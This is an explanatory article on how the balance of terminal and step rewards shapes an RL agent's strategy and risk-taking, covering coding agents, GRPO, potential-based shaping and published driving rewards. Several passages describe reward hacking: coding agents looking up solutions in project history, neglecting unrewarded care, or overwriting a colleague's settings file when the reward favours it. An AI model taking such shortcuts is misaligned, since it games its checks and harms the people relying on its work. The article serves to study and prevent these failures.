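# Rewarding the Result or the Steps: How the Balance Shapes an AI Agent's Strategy and Risk-Taking

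## Rewards at the end of a task and rewards along the way

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The training's designers can reward the result at the end of a task, individual steps along the way, or both. The balance affects which approaches the agent tries, which risks it takes, and how carefully it carries out the intermediate steps.

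### A coding agent with fifty steps

An agent might be given fifty steps to fix a bug in a software project, starting from a written description of the bug. In each step it can open a file, search the project, change some lines or run a command, and then it sees the output. At the end it submits its changes, and a separate program runs tests on them.

Real systems look much like this. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The basic reward, given only at the end, was 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model solved on a single try from about 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues.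 Fifty steps is also an ordinary length. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most solved attempts took between 20 and 60 steps. Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 for language-model agents.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, that means the probabilities it gives to each possible next command, given everything it has seen so far. "Strategy" is the plain word for the same thing. The return is the sum of all rewards in one attempt at the task:

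$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{T-1} w R$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, which can be negative (a penalty). $R$ is the terminal reward for how the task ended, $w$ is its weight, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 1$, passing the tests at step 50 is worth 0.61 and passing them at step 10 is worth 0.91, so discounting gives the agent some incentive to finish sooner even when steps carry no penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, passing at either step is worth the same.

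When every $r_t$ is zero, the undiscounted return is just the terminal reward. This set-up is still common. For example, *AdaStep* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, starts from a reward of 0 before the final step and 1 only for success.

The step weight is the share of the total reward signal that comes from the steps. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a method for agents whose answers no program can check, adjusts this share by multiplying each step's reward by $\lambda$ and the final reward by $1-\lambda$. But $\lambda$ is not the share itself, which also depends on the number of steps and the scale of the two rewards. If each of fifty steps can earn 0.02, the steps together can earn 1, as much as passing the tests. If each can earn 0.1, together they can earn 5, even though the final reward is unchanged. In *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to handle emotional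 conversations with a simulated partner, the coefficient on the step rewards had to be around 10 before they had an effect comparable to that of the outcome.

### When, how often, and what

People tend to talk about "outcome rewards" and "process rewards" as if there were one line with two ends. There are at least three separate questions here: when the reward arrives, how often rewards arrive, and what they measure. Rewards are sparse when they come rarely, often only at the end, and dense when they come at many or all steps. Outcome supervision means training on a judgement of the final result only, and process supervision means training on judgements of the intermediate steps. The coding agent could face any of these:

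| Reward | When | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass | End | Once | The result |
| −0.01 for every step | Each step | Dense | Length of the attempt |
| Change in the share of tests passing | Each step | Dense | The result so far |
| One bonus for reproducing the bug | Midway | Once | Part of the process |
| A reviewer's grade for each step | Each step | Dense | The process |
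| A reviewer's grade for the whole transcript | End | Once | The process |

The flat penalty per step is the easiest to misread, because it is as dense as a reward can be but doesn't distinguish a brilliant step from a useless one. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), which trains an agent to find proofs about security protocols, gives every proof step a base penalty of 1, an idea it takes from AlphaProof, an earlier theorem-proving system. It adds further penalties, for instance for steps that open up too many options. The reward at the end of a task can also discourage long attempts. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the final reward once an attempt passed a threshold number of steps, and the penalty rose linearly to a full point at the maximum number of steps. With a threshold of 30 and a maximum of 50, an attempt of 40 steps would lose half a point.

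Dense rewards can also depend only on the result. *Learning to Present* (2026) trains an agent to make slide presentations and rewards it after each action for the change in the slides' quality, plus a term for the action itself. Suppose quality goes from 0.2 to 0.5, drops to 0.4 and ends at 0.9. The changes are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to 0.7. The intermediate scores cancel, so the undiscounted sum of the changes is always the final quality minus the starting quality. Rewarding each change gives the agent earlier feedback on which action helped.

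Sometimes there is no intermediate progress to reward. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) looked at agents whose work is checked by a program that inspects the final state of a database, a file system or a ledger. In 98% of real attempts, its measure of progress changed at only one turn, the last one that wrote changes, where the agent saved everything in a batch. A designer could attach a progress reward to every turn of such a task and still have a sparse signal.

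A reward that comes only once, at the end, can also judge the process. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, has a language model read a coding agent's whole transcript and score it from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, as independently as possible of whether the tests passed. The score rewards an agent for writing tests that reproduce the bug and for taking failed tests seriously. The judge has instructions not to require a match with the reference solution. *Orchard* classes this as "denser reward", and the score carries more information than a pass or a fail, but it is still one number per attempt. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) grades coding agents in a similar way. A quarter of the grade is for whether the steps were purposeful and made progress, with allowance for a detour or two, and another quarter is for strategy, such as using earlier findings to rule out dead ends.

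The third question, what the reward measures, matters most for how carefully the agent works. *Orchard* points out that a reward for passing tests does not distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. If both earn a reward of 1, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the robust fix, unless robustness also raises the chance of passing. Process neglect is disregard for the quality, safety or honesty of the steps when only the result is rewarded. Reward hacking, a different failure, is earning the reward in a way its designer did not intend. Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display a project's history, because an agent could use them to look up the solution and pass the tests without solving the problem itself.

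### The best policy and the learned policy

Changing the balance between step rewards and the terminal reward can change the best policy, the one with the highest average return. It can also leave the best policy unchanged but change which policy training finds. These effects have different remedies, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

To see the first effect, suppose the coding agent has two strategies. The patient one reads the code, reproduces the bug, uses all fifty steps and passes the tests 80% of the time. The quick one patches the first suspicious line, takes ten steps and passes 50% of the time. If the only reward is 1 for passing the tests, with no discounting, the patient strategy is better, averaging 0.8 against 0.5. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the averages become 0.3 and 0.4, so the quick strategy is better. With a penalty of 0.06 per step, even the quick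 strategy averages −0.1. The best of these options is then to submit nothing on the first step and lose 0.06, so an agent that gives up at once has correctly learned to maximize this reward.

*CARE-PO* (2026), a method for cutting the number of tool calls an agent makes, addresses this problem by multiplying the value of what the agent delivered by an efficiency factor. An attempt that fails to deliver then scores below every attempt that delivers, however few calls it made, which subtracting a penalty for each call would not guarantee. But an agent has to choose a strategy before it knows whether the attempt will succeed. If the patient strategy's efficiency factor is less than five eighths of the quick one's, the quick patch still has the higher average return, since 0.8 times anything below 0.625 is below 0.5. The method can therefore still lead an agent to accept a greater chance of failure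 to save calls.

The second effect depends on how training works. Much recent work on language models uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an above-average attempt more likely and every token in a below-average attempt less likely.

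So if two of ten attempts pass the tests, each passing attempt has an advantage of +2 and each failing one −0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An agent that solves a certain bug once in a hundred tries will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Training will therefore rarely push the agent toward the best policy for that bug, even though that policy may be clear to a human engineer. A small reward for reproducing the bug would distinguish the attempts that made this progress from those that didn't. Adding rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping, and one family of such additions has been proven to leave the best policy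 unchanged.

Even when some attempts pass, GRPO with a single final reward gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Working out which actions led to the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. A transcript review that gives only one score at the end has the same weakness, whatever it measures.

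Song and colleagues ran into the learning problem while training an agent on code repair. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, steps or tokens before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rewriting its own tests. Those attempts earned zero, but when the researchers checked the abandoned patches, about 24.3% had solved the task. The average reward fell, and eventually training collapsed. They fixed this by submitting the work automatically when the budget ran out and giving half the normal reward if it passed. The ideal attempt stayed the same, because solving the task and submitting in time earned the full reward under both rules. But the old rule had given some working repairs the same score as failures, which discouraged checking, among other things.

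One way to separate the two effects is to imagine a training method that always finds the policy with the highest average return. Any differences between two reward schemes that would remain under that method are differences in which policy is best, and the rest are differences in learning.

### Where a taste for risk comes from

An agent is risk-neutral if it chooses between options only by their average return. It is variance-seeking if it prefers a wider spread of returns even when the average is no better. Ordinary reinforcement learning is risk-neutral by design because it aims for the highest average return. If a trained agent gambles, the cause must be the rewards, the task or the training method.

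The reward rule alone can lead an agent to take risks. Suppose there are ten tests. One repair is certain to pass exactly five. Another rewrites the whole module and passes all ten or none, with even odds. If the reward is the share of tests passed, both repairs earn 0.5 on average and a risk-neutral agent has no preference. If the reward is 1 for passing all ten and 0 otherwise, the safe repair earns nothing and the rewrite still earns 0.5 on average, so the agent will pick the rewrite. It looks like a gambler to someone watching the code, but it is still maximising its average reward. Song and colleagues used this all-or-nothing rule, in line with how SWE-bench scores a repair. Tournaments, which reward competitors by rank, can have a similar effect.

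A designer can also build the taste for risk into the training method on purpose. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with an objective based on exponential utility, whose standard form is

$$J = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average reward. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the best reward the model ever gets, and for large negative values it approaches the worst. With $\beta = 2$, an even chance of 0 or 1 counts as 0.72, while a guaranteed 0.5 counts as 0.5. The objective is meant to encourage exploration. A model that already strongly favours one kind of answer has little incentive to try others, and giving more weight to rare high scores pushes it to look further. Unlike the agent that chose the rewrite, this one prefers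 variance, and changing how test results are rewarded would not by itself remove that preference.

### What theory, experiments and observation can each show

Given a task and a reward, we can prove mathematically which policy has the highest average return and whether adding a step reward changes which policy is best. Theory is much less useful for predicting what a large language model will have learned after a few thousand practice problems, because the proofs usually assume that the learner reaches the optimal policy.

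An experiment can show that a reward caused a difference if the researchers change only the reward. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, compared a sparse penalty for misusing tools with a dense, graded one and kept the model, data, reward weights and training settings the same. Training ran more smoothly with the dense penalty, but this is little evidence that the finished model works more carefully. Other experiments vary the weight on the step rewards. In *EIBench*, average scores rose as this weight increased to between 10 and 15, then fell at 20. Removing the step rewards lowered the average from +22.4 to −4.9. *EIBench* attributes this drop to the terminal reward being too sparse to learn from, which is plausible, but the step rewards may also have changed which conversation earns the most reward. Distinguishing these explanations would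 take a further test, such as giving the model without step rewards far more training to see whether it catches up.

Researchers can observe the systems people use, including the most capable ones, to establish whether a model skips checks or games its tests, and how often, but observation is a poor way to find out why. Song and colleagues complain that many leading systems are closed, which hides how their developers trained them. Without knowing which rewards the developers used, an outsider cannot tell whether a bad habit came from the reward at the end of the task, from the step rewards, or from something the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

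## Calculation: how the ratio of rewards sets the risk an agent accepts

If an agent maximizes its average return, we can calculate from the rewards how much risk it will take. The calculation also shows why raising the reward for the final result makes an agent more careful in some tasks and more reckless in others.

### Only the ratios matter

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number $k$ also multiplies each policy's average return by $k$, since $\mathbb{E}[kG] = k\,\mathbb{E}[G]$. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. A coding agent that earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.01 per step faces the same choice as one that earns 100 and loses 1 per step, because in both cases the reward for passing equals the total penalty for 100 steps.

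Adding the same number to every reward is riskier. Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this leaves the best policies unchanged if all attempts from a given situation have the same length, which isn't true of most tasks that end in success or failure. If the designer adds 0.02 to every reward in the coding task, each step's reward changes from -0.01 to 0.01, and the agent gains by prolonging the attempt.

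Multiplying all rewards by the same factor can still affect learning, depending on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the factor cancels out. Other algorithms clip large rewards. In Knox's example, the agent gets a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips everything to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to the same size as the reward for arriving.

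### A robot on a grid

The standard illustration is a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Gao (2021) works through it in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid with three rows and four columns. The bottom right corner is an exit worth +1, and the cell just above it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second cell of the middle row. The robot moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every step carries a fixed penalty, and there is no discounting.

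Two five-move routes lead to the good exit. One goes down the left side and along the bottom. The other goes along the top and then down past the bad exit, where a sideways slip ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

| Cost per step | Best policy | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | Bottom route. Next to the bad exit, push against the wall until a slip moves the robot away | 0% |
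| 0.04 | Bottom route. After a slip into the top row, turn back | 1.4% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Bottom route. After a slip into the top row, carry on past the bad exit | 2.7% |
| Above 1.6284 | Along the top and into the bad exit | 79% or more |

The ranges and policies are Gao's, and the last column follows from the slip probabilities. Solving the same equations for penalties between Gao's ranges shows where the robot changes its route. At about 0.73 per step, it switches to the top route, still aiming for the good exit, and its chance of ending at −1 jumps from 3.6% to 19%. The top route takes no fewer moves, but a slip there can end the attempt early, which at this penalty is an advantage even if the robot ends at −1. From about 1.56, the robot aims for the bad exit instead. A small change in the penalty per step can therefore change the risk a lot or not at all.

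If steps earn something instead of costing something, the best policy is to avoid both exits forever.

In *MDP*, Hahsler programs the same grid with a penalty of 0.04 per step and gets a value of 0.745 for the starting cell, compared with Gao's 0.705. The values differ by one step's penalty because Hahsler's robot isn't penalized for the move into an exit. This raises the value of every route by the same amount, so the best policy is the same.

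The scaling rule extends these results to other rewards. If the exits are worth +10 and −10, every threshold is ten times as high. A robot that loses 1 per step would end at the bad exit 2.7% of the time instead of 19%.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a safe route always succeeds and takes $n$ steps. A short route saves $d$ of those steps but fails with probability $q$. Each step costs $c$, reaching the goal earns $G$, and failing costs $F$. The average returns are

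$$\text{safe: } G - cn \qquad\qquad \text{short: } (1-q)G - qF - c(n-d)$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $cd - q(G+F)$, so the short route pays when

$$cd > q(G+F)$$

The goal reward is added to the failure penalty because an agent that fails misses the reward and incurs the penalty. A larger goal reward therefore makes the agent less willing to risk failure. With $d=4$, $q=0.1$ and $F=1$, the agent does better on the short route once the step penalty exceeds 0.05 if $G=1$, but only once it exceeds 0.275 if $G=10$. With the step penalty fixed at 0.05, the agent accepts a failure chance of up to 10% when $G=1$ and up to 1.8% when $G=10$.

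The same rule applies to the earlier choice between a patient repair and a quick patch. The quick patch avoids 40 step penalties of 0.01 each, or 0.4 in total, but adds 0.3 to the chance of failure. The agent therefore does better with the patch if the reward for passing the tests is less than about 1.33. A designer who thinks the agent chooses quick patches too often could raise that reward to 2 without changing the step penalty.

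This would not work if the time pressure came only from discounting. With no step cost and no failure penalty, the short route is better when $1-q > \gamma^d$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and four saved steps, it is better whenever the chance of failure is below 3.9%, however large $G$ is. A bigger goal reward increases the value of hurrying and the value of succeeding in the same proportion.

### Harm that does not end the task

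Now suppose a shortcut does damage but lets the agent carry on. For example, a coding agent might overwrite a colleague's settings file to make its own repair more likely to pass. The designer has set a penalty of 1 for overwriting the file, and doing so raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent gains $0.2G - 1$ on average, so overwriting increases its expected reward once $G$ exceeds 5. The best policy is therefore to leave the file alone at $G=4$ but overwrite it at $G=10$. To deter the agent at $G=10$, the penalty would have to exceed 2, or 4 if the designer's checks catch only half of such cases.

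The two worked cases fit into one formula. Let $\Delta p$ be the change a shortcut makes to the chance of success, and $h$ the average penalty for the harm it does along the way. The shortcut changes the average return by

$$\Delta p\,(G+F) + cd - h$$

A larger $G$ discourages a shortcut that endangers the result (negative $\Delta p$), encourages one that helps (positive $\Delta p$), and has no effect on the choice if the shortcut makes no difference to the result. One increase in the terminal reward could therefore make a coding agent test its repair more thoroughly and also make it more likely to overwrite other people's files. If nobody has attached a penalty to the harm, $h$ is zero and even a tiny improvement in the chance of success is enough to favor the harmful shortcut.

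Economists study a similar problem with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measures of some of the results, not the effort itself, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on each measure. When the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. Workers paid by the piece, for example, may produce more at the expense of quality or neglect the machines they use. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

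Their main result is that the bonus for a measurable task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well. For the coding agent, passing the tests is the measurable task, and taking care with everything the tests do not cover is the unmeasured one. The agent's limited budget of steps corresponds to the worker's attention.

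The fixed wage would not work for an AI agent, though. A person on a flat salary will usually still do some work, but an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Other remedies in the model apply better to agents. An employer who can't measure a task well can restrict the activities that compete with it, much as Song and colleagues blocked the commands that could reveal a solution. The employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else. Similarly, a developer could have a second agent review changes and make its reward independent of whether the tests pass.

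### The crash risk in published driving rewards

The break-even calculation can also go from a set of rewards to the risk they imply. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) does this for research on self-driving cars. It calculates the chance of a crash at which driving would be as good as leaving the car parked, according to the rewards used in a given study.

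Knox's slides give a simple example in which the reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. With a one-in-ten chance of crashing, driving averages 4, so the best policy is to drive, even though the rewards seem to rank the outcomes sensibly. If $q$ is the chance of a crash, driving and parking break even when $10(1-q) - 50q = 0$, or one crash in six trips. To lower that threshold to one in a million, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million. Intuition is a poor guide to these numbers, because −50 already sounds severe next to +10.

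Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. They first compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers, the crash had the higher return. Rewards for progress can easily produce this. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road before it crashes and loses 1 for the crash, it finishes with 3, against 0 for staying parked, so even a certain crash earns more than not driving.

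For a fairer comparison with people, they converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision. In the example with a crash penalty of 50, the car breaks even when it completes five trips for every one on which it crashes halfway. That is one collision per 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 kilometres if trips are 10 kilometres long. By the team's rough estimate of how often drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash, none of the nine sets of rewards required the car to drive more safely than they do. Even the strictest set would favour driving over parking at 2,000 times their crash rate.

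These figures show how much risk the rewards would justify, not how often the trained cars crashed. One of the nine papers covers a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the calculation were off by a lot.

Small crash penalties may help an agent learn. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to solving it by changing the task. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Both approaches keep the final task aligned with the risk people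 would accept while letting the agent practise.

The way researchers choose rewards may explain some of the errors. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox also reports a study of reinforcement learning experts in which 83% set rewards by ranking situations from best to worst. A ranking puts a crash below a parked car, but it doesn't specify how much worse the crash is, and that difference determines how much risk of crashing the agent accepts.

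### How large a penalty has to be

A designer who wants the safest possible agent could ask for a penalty large enough to work whatever the other rewards are. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive one for tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the attempt. They call a policy safe if it makes the chance of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. Their threshold for the reward at an unsafe state is

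$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. $D$ is the longest average duration of an attempt, across all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. $C$ measures how much control the agent has over whether it ends safely. It is 1 when the results of actions are deterministic and approaches 0 as they depend more on chance. If the reward at every unsafe state is below $\bar{R}$, the best policy is safe.

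Their smallest example has a safe goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away, with a penalty of 1 for each step. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the task with the smallest total penalty. The formula gives $(-1-0)\times 2/1 = -2$, so the agent does better to walk to the goal when the unsafe state's penalty is above 2. The robot that heads for the bad exit to escape a high step penalty has the same incentive.

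The threshold grows quickly in larger tasks. For a coding agent with rewards between −0.01 and 1, attempts of up to fifty steps and full control, it is −50.5, about fifty times the reward for success. If $C$ is only 0.1, it is −505. The formula is better treated as a worst-case guarantee than as the exact threshold Nangue Tasse and colleagues present, because a smaller penalty is sometimes enough. Suppose an agent can reach either a goal worth 1 or an unsafe state in a single move, with no other rewards. The formula gives −1, but the best policy is already safe with no penalty.

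Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 on a small grid with a lava pit, where a random action replaced the robot's chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. In their method, the agent instead estimates the penalty as it learns, from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any situation. In a simulated robot task where any collision ended the attempt, this method led to far fewer collisions than three standard methods, but also to lower returns. The newer version, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), uses the gap itself as the penalty and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

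*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a related result for failures that the agent can avoid. Above some finite penalty, every best policy avoids failure, and those policies are also the best ones under an outright ban on failing. But the penalty may have to be enormous if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. When an action makes failure inevitable fifty steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about half a percent of its size when the agent evaluates that action. The designer would have to make the penalty nearly 200 times as large to compensate, compared with about 1.7 times as large for a discount factor of 0.99.

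None of this helps much with the overwritten settings file. The threshold in *ROSARL* covers only harm that ends the attempt, and it treats all such harm as equally bad, so a broken vase counts the same as an injured child. The designer still has to choose a penalty for each lesser harm and revise it whenever the reward for success goes up.

If a filter blocks a dangerous action, designers don't have to choose a penalty for it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues study a filter that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Methods that only limit the average amount of harm can still allow a disaster on a single run. Oh and colleagues prove that this can't happen, during training or afterwards, if the filter blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and no others. They also prove that the agent can still reach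 the highest return available to any safe policy. In simulated robot tasks, they recorded no violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without the filter. Engineers can sometimes come close to such a filter for a robot among known obstacles, but nobody has a complete list of the actions to block for a coding agent that can run any command.

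## Theory: when step rewards change the best strategy, and when they only change learning

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal. More training would not have fixed this, since the rewards favoured circling.

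Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can gain more than 100 by repeating this. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, going forward and back earns −2 in total, the same as before the designer added the bonus.

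### Rewarding progress without changing the task

The same repair works in any task. The designer gives each state (each situation the agent can be in) a number $\Phi$, called its potential, that indicates how promising the state is. When a step takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the step reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever values the designer chooses for $\Phi$.

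The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over three steps, the discounted step rewards are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big)$$

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over $N$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

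The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state comes before its first action. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. The step rewards therefore change every policy's average return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of all policies stays the same. A policy that is nearly optimal with the step rewards is also nearly optimal without them.

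Suppose a bicycle can ride around a loop of three places, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 1 and 3. From C it can also leave the loop for a goal worth 5. One designer gives a bonus for every increase in potential and ignores decreases. Another uses the formula, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Move | Bonus for increases only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 2 | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 |
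| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 |
| One lap, discounted | 2.8 | 0 |

With the bonus for increases only, circling forever is worth $2.8/(1-0.9^3)$, or about 10.3, and riding from A through B and C to the goal is worth 6.85, so the best policy is to circle. With the potential-based reward, circling is worth 0 and riding to the goal is worth 4.05, the same as with no step rewards. (The goal has a potential of 0.) If the bicycle starts at B, the potential-based rewards add up to −1 whether it circles forever or rides to the goal.

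Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number, can alter the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against reading this as proof that all other step rewards are harmful. A designer who knows how the environment works may be able to show that a particular one is safe. The flat penalty that made a quick patch better than a patient repair is harmful. It isn't potential-based, because its total depends on how many steps the agent takes.

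Under the theorem, even a potential $\Phi$ that points the wrong way preserves the best policy, though it may slow learning. The ideal potential is each state's true value, meaning the highest average return the agent can get from there. With that potential, the best action in every state has an average immediate reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

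Nobody knows the true values in advance, but they are often easy to estimate roughly. Ng and colleagues used a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated that a move toward the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal then has a potential of −10. In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, and the potential depended on how many flags it had collected. A designer could likewise raise the potential for a coding agent once it has reproduced the bug, and again once it has found the faulty line.

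Designers often want to revise the potential during training. Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that this leaves the best strategy unchanged if each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. The potentials still cancel because the value used on arrival at a state is used again on departure. They no longer cancel if the training program later recalculates only one of a stored step's two values with a newer potential.

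### The potential at the end of an attempt

Most tasks do end, and then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this leftover term can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending yields $1000\gamma$ and the second yields $100 + 10\gamma$. The worthless first ending therefore gives the higher total whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the totals are 990 and about 110.

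The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The step rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ however the attempt goes, because the last step cancels whatever the agent gained by reaching promising states. Grześ notes that dropping the shaping reward for the last step isn't enough, since the states just before the two endings could differ in the same way. The rule also applies to attempts that run out of time. A state where one attempt ends can keep its usual potential when another attempt only passes through it.

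Rewarding progress can change a coding agent's best strategy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 otherwise, and no tests pass at the start. One repair always passes nine tests. Another passes all ten with probability 0.4 and none otherwise. Their average rewards are 0 and 0.4, so the second repair is better. Now suppose the designer also rewards the change in the share of tests passing after every step, with no discounting. These changes add up to the final share, so the averages become 0.9 and 0.8, and the best choice switches to the repair that always fails a test. If the potential, which here is the share of tests passing, is set to zero when the agent submits its work, the averages return to 0 and 0.4.

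Designers who prefer the repair that passes nine tests can give partial credit in the terminal reward, where its effect on the agent's choices is easier to see.

Klassen's row of positions breaks the rule because its goal has a potential of 9. This causes no trouble, since every attempt ends at the same goal and the leftover term is therefore the same for every policy. The potential at the end matters when an attempt can end in more than one way, as almost every attempt by a real agent can.

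### When graded steps lead to the same choices

Potential-based rewards are a safe recipe, but many step rewards come from a reviewer or a trained model that grades the work and has no potential behind it. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the condition such grades have to meet. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far in an attempt. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of next actions that give the best possible chance of a good final outcome, and $\mathcal{A}_S(h)$ the set that gives the highest possible total of future step rewards. Their Proposition 5.1 is that every policy that maximizes the step rewards also maximizes the outcome if and only if

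$$\mathcal{A}_S(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

This is nearly true by definition, but it shows a designer what to check. Every action with the highest grade must be optimal for the outcome, but the other actions don't need to be ranked correctly. If an action that is worse for the outcome ties for the highest grade, the condition fails because the step rewards give the agent no reason to avoid that action.

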